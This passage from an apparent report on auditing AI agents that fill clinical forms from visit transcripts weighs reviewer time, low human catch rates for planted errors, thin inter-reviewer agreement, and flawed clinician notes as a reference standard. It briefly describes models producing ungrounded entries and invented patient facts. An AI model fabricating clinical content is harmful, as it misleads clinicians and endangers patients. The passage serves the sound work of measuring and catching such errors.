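Reviewing 648 flags at two minutes each would take about 22 hours, compared with 233 hours for all 7,000 entries. The reviewer needs the form's exact question, the agent's entry and the passage that might support it, with the surrounding lines and the speaker's name. With only a page reference, the reviewer would still have to search the page for the right words. If the detector found no passage, the reviewer has to read the call transcript, or at least search it, to confirm that the question never came up. Grouping the flags by call avoids reading the same transcript five times.

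Reviewers miss many errors that nothing directs them to. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. If a clinic's reviewers recognised a third of the 315 flagged entries that were ungrounded, they would correct 105 of the original 350. They may well do better, since flags direct them to specific entries, but a clinic should measure this before it relies on review as a safeguard.

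Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. In the study of emergency visits, a medical student and a graduate student independently checked 100 of the model's explanations for invented social facts and other errors. They agreed on all 100 and judged 99 accurate, so their agreement about errors rests on a single case. The prompt also gave the model each patient's details, and the model only had to explain them, so it was unlikely to invent any.

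A clinician's own note is also an unreliable standard for checking an agent's form. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 reference notes by clinicians, from two public collections, with the transcripts of the same visits. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. More than half of the discrepancies were missing facts, which a concise note may leave out for good reason, but others were outright errors or guesses stated as certain. An auditor who compares an agent's form with such a note could mark a grounded entry as invented because the clinician never wrote it down, so the auditor should compare the form with the transcript instead.
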